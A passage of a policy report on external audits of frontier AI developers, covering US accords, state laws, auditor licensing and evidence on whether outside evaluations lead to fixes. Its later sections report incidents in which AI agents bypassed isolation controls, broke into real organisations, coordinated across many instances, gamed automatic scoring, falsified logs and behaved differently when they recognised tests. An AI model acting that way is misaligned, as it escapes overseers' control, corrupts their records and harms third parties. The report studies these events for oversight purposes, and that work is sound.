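3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

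The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce how it plans to put the controls in place, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have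 no deadline for finishing their work.

Companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards for the controls are due, and the board committees are due to meet by the day of the standards deadline. The first board reviews will therefore probably take place before any auditor has had time to test much. The reviews could confirm that a company has hired an auditor and written some rules, but could hardly confirm that the rules work.

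The published commitments also do not specify who counts as independent, how much access the auditor gets or whether any of the findings will be made public. OpenAI is counting its pilot with embedded evaluators towards the accord, but another company could also meet the deadline by hiring a consulting firm to read its policies.

The government might still pressure developers without a law. In October the task force told them to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Companies that want government contracts or goodwill have reason to listen. But that pressure depends on who is in office, and officials could apply it to some companies and not others.

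### Proposals in Congress and the states

The Great American AI Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June 2026, would go much further than the accord. CAISI would set safety outcomes and license private verifiers to monitor frontier models continuously. Fathom reports that a verifier that found a violation or an imminent threat would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could go to court.

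Anthropic's position has changed since its June framework, which called for licensed evaluators and government power to block a dangerous release. In October Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

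The leaked bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The wording matters because a federal law that displaced the Illinois act without requiring an equally strict audit would remove the only audit mandate in the country. The test of an imminent catastrophe is also hard to meet, because an evaluator might find that a model could help someone make a pathogen but not know of anyone who planned to try.

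The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) takes a third approach and would first create standards, measurements and evaluation tools, starting with voluntary ones.

Virginia ordered a study of licensed verifiers in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. California went furthest of the states in September with two laws about auditors, though neither makes a developer hire one. The regulatory news service MLex (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic backed both laws and the Illinois act. The companies may want higher standards or expect to meet these ones easily, but their support is at least evidence that the cost doesn't worry them.

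### Registration, licences and a supervisor for auditors

A register is a list of the people who do a job. Accreditation means that a recognised body has checked their competence. A licence is permission to do work that would be illegal without it. California has combined these in an unusual way.

*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires California to open a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit, which the companion law defines as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registration therefore works as a licence, though the official summary mainly describes the information auditors must submit, a fee and rules of conduct.

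The companion law contains the fuller check on auditors' competence, but that check is optional. The law requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how an auditor can become an "independent verification organisation", or IVO (enacted text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency will judge applicants' expertise and independence. Auditors can work without the title, and developers need not use an auditor who has it.

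The IVO idea comes from Fathom. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the bill. In Fathom's version, the government sets the safety outcomes and licensed private organisations compete to verify them. Participation is voluntary for companies, except for catastrophic risks, where Fathom thinks it should be compulsory.

California enacted only part of this. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the standards, and the software trade association BSA welcomed the change. California will now have approved verifiers before it has settled what they should check. Working groups will still help to identify standards, but the law doesn't require anyone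 to decide how safe a model must be.

The main precedent for supervising auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit corporation that Congress created after Enron collapsed. The board registers audit firms, writes auditing standards and inspects finished audits, and it can fine a firm or end its registration. It gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, so it doesn't need auditors' goodwill to survive. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, supervises the board.

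An AI version could use a similar levy. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running its act, so adding the cost of supervising their auditors would not require a new kind of fee.

### From application to removal

A firm applying to become an IVO in California would send the agency its qualifications, the tests and methods it planned to use, and supporting documents. The agency would check whether the firm had enough technical staff and whether any company it assessed could control its conclusions. The firm could accept payment from those companies at market rates, but not a fee that depended on the result.

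To carry out covered audits from 2029, the firm would also have to register, pay an annual fee and show its registration number in its advertising. Its auditors could not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Earlier, stricter versions of AB 1405 banned auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The legislature replaced those fixed periods with the ban on job talks during the audit and a general rule against relationships that would impair independence, so an auditor could apply to the company as soon as the audit ended.

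Once admitted, an IVO would report each year on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence. Members of the public could report misconduct by registered auditors, and the agency could investigate. This oversight depends heavily on auditors' own disclosures and on somebody noticing a problem. Neither the auditor nor the developer is likely to complain about a lenient audit, because it suits them both.

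PCAOB inspectors select finished audits without waiting for complaints, read the auditors' working papers and question the people who did the work. In 2023 they found that 46% of the audits they examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky, but 46% is still high for a profession with detailed standards and a century of practice.

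The PCAOB's inspection schedule would need to change for AI. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, every AI auditor would count as small. At the pace of OpenAI's autumn releases, about 11 weeks apart, a developer could launch 14 models in three years. AI auditors would therefore need inspections at least once a year.

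An inspector also needs to see the evidence the auditor saw, but Illinois lets developers stop auditors from copying or keeping it. The supervisor could solve this by making the developer keep the test results, logs and documents on its own premises until an inspector has had a chance to examine them.

Under SB 813, the agency must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It must consider false statements in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, poor records, security lapses, failure to follow standards, and other conduct that casts doubt on the firm's integrity or competence. Under AB 1405, the agency can strike an auditor off the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Neither the text of SB 813 nor the summary of AB 1405 covers what happens to the audits a firm completed before its removal. Unless someone repeated those audits, readers would keep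 relying on the work of a firm that the state had removed.

### Should an audit protect a company in court?

Under early versions of SB 813, if a certified model injured someone who then sued, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have to prove otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that the legislature later dropped this presumption. Under the final law, the fact that a company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case over harm.

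Supporters of legal protection argue that companies won't volunteer for an expensive inspection unless they get something in return. Fathom lists "legal clarity" among the things participants earn. Courts have little experience judging whether a frontier developer was careful, and a company that met a demanding public standard might reasonably expect that to count in its favor.

The invented developer from the earlier release decision shows the difficulty. It would make $200 million by releasing its model unchanged, or $140 million by adding a safeguard that cut its expected share of the harm from $100 million to $10 million. Suppose certification gave complete immunity from lawsuits, which is far more than SB 813 ever offered.

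Immunity is worth more to a developer if its verifier is lenient. If a strict verifier insisted on the safeguard, immunity would add only $10 million, because the safeguard would already have removed most of the developer's liability. The developer would make $150 million, less than the $200 million it could make with neither safeguard nor certificate. If a lenient verifier certified the model without the safeguard, immunity would add $100 million and the developer would make $300 million.

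A presumption that victims can rebut is much weaker than immunity, and a good standard would require the safeguard. But the example suggests that protection should come only after a supervisor has shown that it can catch lenient verifiers. California's final wording is a reasonable place to start, because it lets a court give weight to a thorough audit and very little to a superficial one.

### Capture, lenient auditors and too few firms

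Regulators can come to serve the industry they supervise, which economists call "capture". PCAOB staff who had left for the accounting firm KPMG, or hoped to, gave it confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and KPMG staff went back and improved the paperwork. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and over cheating in internal exams. An AI supervisor would recruit from an even smaller group of people, so it would need long cooling-off periods for its own inspectors, even if auditors have none.

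California's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The state needs the engineers' knowledge, and companies may notice when a competitor proposes a rule that suits only itself. They are less likely to object to a rule that they can all meet easily.

Licensing sets a minimum standard, but it doesn't stop developers from looking for the most lenient firm that meets it. Suppose each licensed auditor has a 20% chance of excusing a particular weakness, and a developer can sound out several before hiring one. The chance that at least one would excuse it is 49% with three auditors (1 − 0.8³) and 67% with five. If a supervisor assigned the auditor, the chance would stay at 20% however many firms there were.

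This creates a conflict within the IVO model, which relies on competition to improve quality and keep prices down. More firms would ease the shortage of auditors but give developers more chances to find a lenient one. Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification. Anthropic's June framework proposed safeguards against shopping for evaluators. Assigning auditors to developers, the simplest of these safeguards, was part of the package that worked in Gujarat, but the Illinois act lets developers choose their own.

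Having too few audit firms also makes them harder to discipline. If only three could audit a frontier developer, a supervisor might hesitate to remove even a bad one, because the other two would have to take over its clients and conflicts of interest might prevent them from accepting some. Accounting has faced a similar problem since Arthur Andersen's collapse reduced the number of largest firms from five to four.

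People who think these laws came too early mainly cite the shortage of qualified auditors. A coalition including the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators in 2025 that AB 1405 would require audits before comprehensive standards or qualified auditors existed, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. BSA called a state framework for IVOs premature even after the August amendments. The complaint about standards is hard to dismiss, because Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accounting, and frontier AI has no equivalent standards.

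The complaint applies less to California's laws because they don't require audits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described the register as a way to identify reliable auditors "should such auditing be required by law in the future". The complaint applies more to the Illinois mandate, because its first audits can begin on the day that California's criteria for IVOs are due, a year before California has to open its register.

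Illinois tries to widen the supply of auditors by letting them contract with specialists instead of employing them. A large accounting firm could provide the audit procedures and hire an evaluator for the technical work. But the act bars any auditor that has a financial interest in the developer, or in which the developer has one, and the Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". The term plainly covers shares, but it is unclear whether it covers the millions a consultancy earns from helping clients use the developer's models. If it does, the act could exclude several of the largest candidates.

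The AI auditing profession will probably not mature before audits are required, because firms have little reason to train auditors until somebody has to hire them. Illinois gave developers almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits, and Levi and colleagues suggest that companies use the time for a trial run. When the accord's six signatories set a deadline for finding an auditor, they gave themselves 28 days, and they will all be recruiting from the same small group of auditors.

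## What outside evaluations have found and changed

Rules that require outside checks are based on the assumption that developers will act on the findings. The largest attempt to test that assumption is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which four researchers published through Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

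The researchers picked out 211 unfavourable test results that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might point to a real hazard, as defined in developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a public response from the company, which counted only if it documented a specific and proportionate fix, such as a changed model, a new safeguard or restricted access, and explicitly linked that fix to the finding.

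No such response was found for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% includes any finding that a company fixed quietly, or fixed publicly without crediting the evaluator, so it may overstate the share that developers ignored. If companies had quietly fixed half of these 154 findings, the share with a fix would rise from 14% to 57%. The sample also leaves out problems that testers reported privately and never published, which may be the ones that companies fixed most readily. Companies also had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

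The lead author, Stephen Casper, also helped write the audit plan by Brundage and colleagues, so he has a known view on whether the present system is good enough. But the study gives good support for the narrower conclusion that someone who reads a published warning about a model usually can't find out what the company did about it.

### The main cases

Individual cases give more detail about what outsiders could see and what happened next.

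| Who looked | With what access | What they found | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and AISI (2025) | Products and safeguards, some before release | Security flaws in an OpenAI agent, and ways round Anthropic's filters | Fixed the flaws and redesigned part of the filters |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, testing each other (2025) | Released models with some safeguards relaxed | Weaknesses on both sides | Made no change clearly due to the tests |
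| METR, on Anthropic's sabotage risk reports (2025–26) | Unredacted reports and other materials | Broad agreement, with some gaps in the analysis | Revised a report |
| METR, in its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) | Internal models and confidential information at four companies | Agents could plausibly escape human control on a small scale | Approved what METR could disclose; effect on practice unclear |
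| METR and Redwood Research, at OpenAI (2026) | Six days on site and about 1,300 records of agents' work | Large-scale cooperation between agents that should have been isolated | Supplied more data and tightened security |

### Problems that developers fixed

The government tests of 2025 provide some of the most direct evidence that outside checks lead to changes. OpenAI said in September that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said the same month that the two institutes had tested early versions of its filters and that it had changed the filters' design as a result. Both companies said who had found the problems and what they had changed, as the Belfer researchers would want. But the companies wrote these accounts themselves and had little reason to publicise tests that led to no changes.

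METR (2026) reported in March that one of its researchers had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had since patched.

Someone also needs to check that a fix works. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the safeguards worked.

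The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models are weaker evidence that outside evaluations lead to changes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 too willing to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI said its newer model, GPT-5, had improved on several of the weaknesses. But it had released GPT-5 about three weeks before the two companies published their results, so it may have made those improvements without using Anthropic's findings.

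### Reviews of a developer's reasoning

METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports examined the company's arguments instead of testing a model from scratch. In 2025 Anthropic argued that there was a very low, but not negligible, risk that the actions of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 themselves would contribute to a later catastrophe, which it calls sabotage risk. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts so that METR could judge whether the redactions hid anything important. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

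The next review, of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, had a more visible effect. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) called the evidence in the 11 February version "generally clearly represented" but called for more analysis in places. Anthropic gave METR a revised version on 3 March, and METR (2026) reviewed it and published both reviews. METR (2026) followed the same process in May with Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that automates research. In these cases Anthropic changed a document, which could improve later decisions but doesn't make any existing model safer.

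METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report show how much access matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. It relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Anthropic also shared extensive private data for a second review, which covered the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outside check should bring this sort of disagreement to light, but this one came late. METR published the review on 5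 November, 16 weeks after the date it concerned, and Anthropic had released newer models in September.

### The warning before the Hugging Face breach

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without humans knowing.

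In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's warning covered all four companies and was based on earlier models, so OpenAI could not have learned from it which system to repair. OpenAI had taken part in the assessment, but a general warning was not enough to prevent the breach.

Outside evaluators did not discover the breach either. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, apparently without knowing who was behind it. Three days later, one of OpenAI's own security alerts led the company to discover that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen warning signs in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant those signs were.

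A better test before release would probably not have helped. METR had published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, but that model accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the attack. The rest were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

### What the outside investigators added

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and invited METR and Redwood Research to study why the agents behaved as they did. Two people from METR and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them about 1,300 records. METR estimates that the larger set contains a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

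The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to trick the automatic scoring. The agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records, although the investigators saw only small trials of this. Later investigators will need to know that agents can tamper with the logs.

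The records were too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

OpenAI has since isolated its test systems more strictly and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the outside investigation informed the company's own analysis. But the breach would have forced OpenAI to make changes even without the investigation, and METR's agreement with the company did not cover whether the planned fixes would work.

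### Problems that developers found themselves

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests, although no regulator or evaluator had required it to. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

The search missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic's staff found in August while gathering records to share with METR. Preparing for an outside review can therefore expose a problem before the reviewers have read anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

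Anthropic also corrected its first explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because a faulty set-up had connected the models to the internet and the models kept describing what they saw as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had dismissed good evidence that their targets were real. Its tests before release had not detected misbehaviour this severe. The company deserves credit for publishing the correction, but it had initially accepted the explanation that reflected better on its models. It has since given METR wide access to investigate, initially for eight weeks.

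An outside partner had built the faulty test environment in all four cases, so involving outsiders can also create risks. AISI learned this from its own work. According to its *Incident Report*, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July with the models' safeguards against hacking off and internet access deliberately on. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, and nine of those were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5.

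AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic after the agents had been active for several days, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but admits that in several cases only an alert human had prevented harm. AISI is adding live monitoring and stricter limits on internet access, and plans to have METR review the incident.

### Why test results are hard to interpret

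Evaluators still have trouble telling what their tests measure. Huo (2026) notes in the NPR report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that "questions abound about the state of the science" even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outsiders.

Some tests contain errors. The developers of ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI's agents were taking, estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken into by the intended method. A model that scored 60% might therefore have solved every task it could solve honestly. The faulty tasks also affected the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

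Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes a Google DeepMind test of AI research ability on which a model scored about 0.15. When DeepMind recalculated the result to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. For example, a model with a 15% chance of success on each attempt has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.85⁸) of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. A single attempt is a fair test if one mistake would end an attack, but several attempts are fairer if the user can keep trying.

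The tools and instructions around a model can matter even more. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier tests treated models like chatbots, so their results are a poor guide to agents that work for hours with other software. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would attack the systems around it. With the tools and instructions that ChatGPT uses, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. Two honest testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one tested it in the setup customers use and the other in the setup the company uses for its own experiments.

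It is also hard to recreate a dangerous situation without the model noticing, which is another example of evaluation awareness. In Anthropic's simulation of its most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do in the real world.

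Even a perfect measurement of risk would not determine how much risk is too much. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes companies' safety frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds. METR had seen Anthropic's private evidence on automated research and still disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had reached the warning level. More access might not settle such a dispute, because the two sides may disagree about what the threshold means.

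### Why nobody can yet show that outside checks reduce harm

The Gujarat researchers could compare factories under the new audit rules with similar factories under the old ones. No such comparison exists for AI, because developers mostly choose for themselves whether to give outside evaluators access. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 published evaluation reports, 12 written in partnership with developers and three about Chinese models. If companies that cooperate with METR turned out to have fewer accidents, that might be because they were more careful to begin with.

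The published cases are also a biased sample. A company is more likely to announce a problem it fixed quickly than one it chose not to fix, and confidentiality agreements can keep both from being published. Evaluators have reasons to publicise a striking discovery rather than a month of uneventful testing. These biases run in different directions, so readers can't correct for them by assuming that the truth is better or worse than the published cases suggest.

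It would take several years of incident counts to show whether outside checks reduce accidents, and both the models and the checks would have changed by then. Suppose the industry averages four serious incidents a year. Even if outside checks had no effect, chance alone would produce a year with two or fewer incidents about 24% of the time, so one such year would not show that the checks had halved the rate. Better checking can also raise the count, as it did when Anthropic found a fourth incident while preparing its records for METR.

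It would be much easier to measure whether developers respond to findings. The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended similar formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the fault and checking the fix. If developers had to record what they did about each serious finding, including decisions to do nothing, researchers could at least replace the 86% with a figure for how often companies act.
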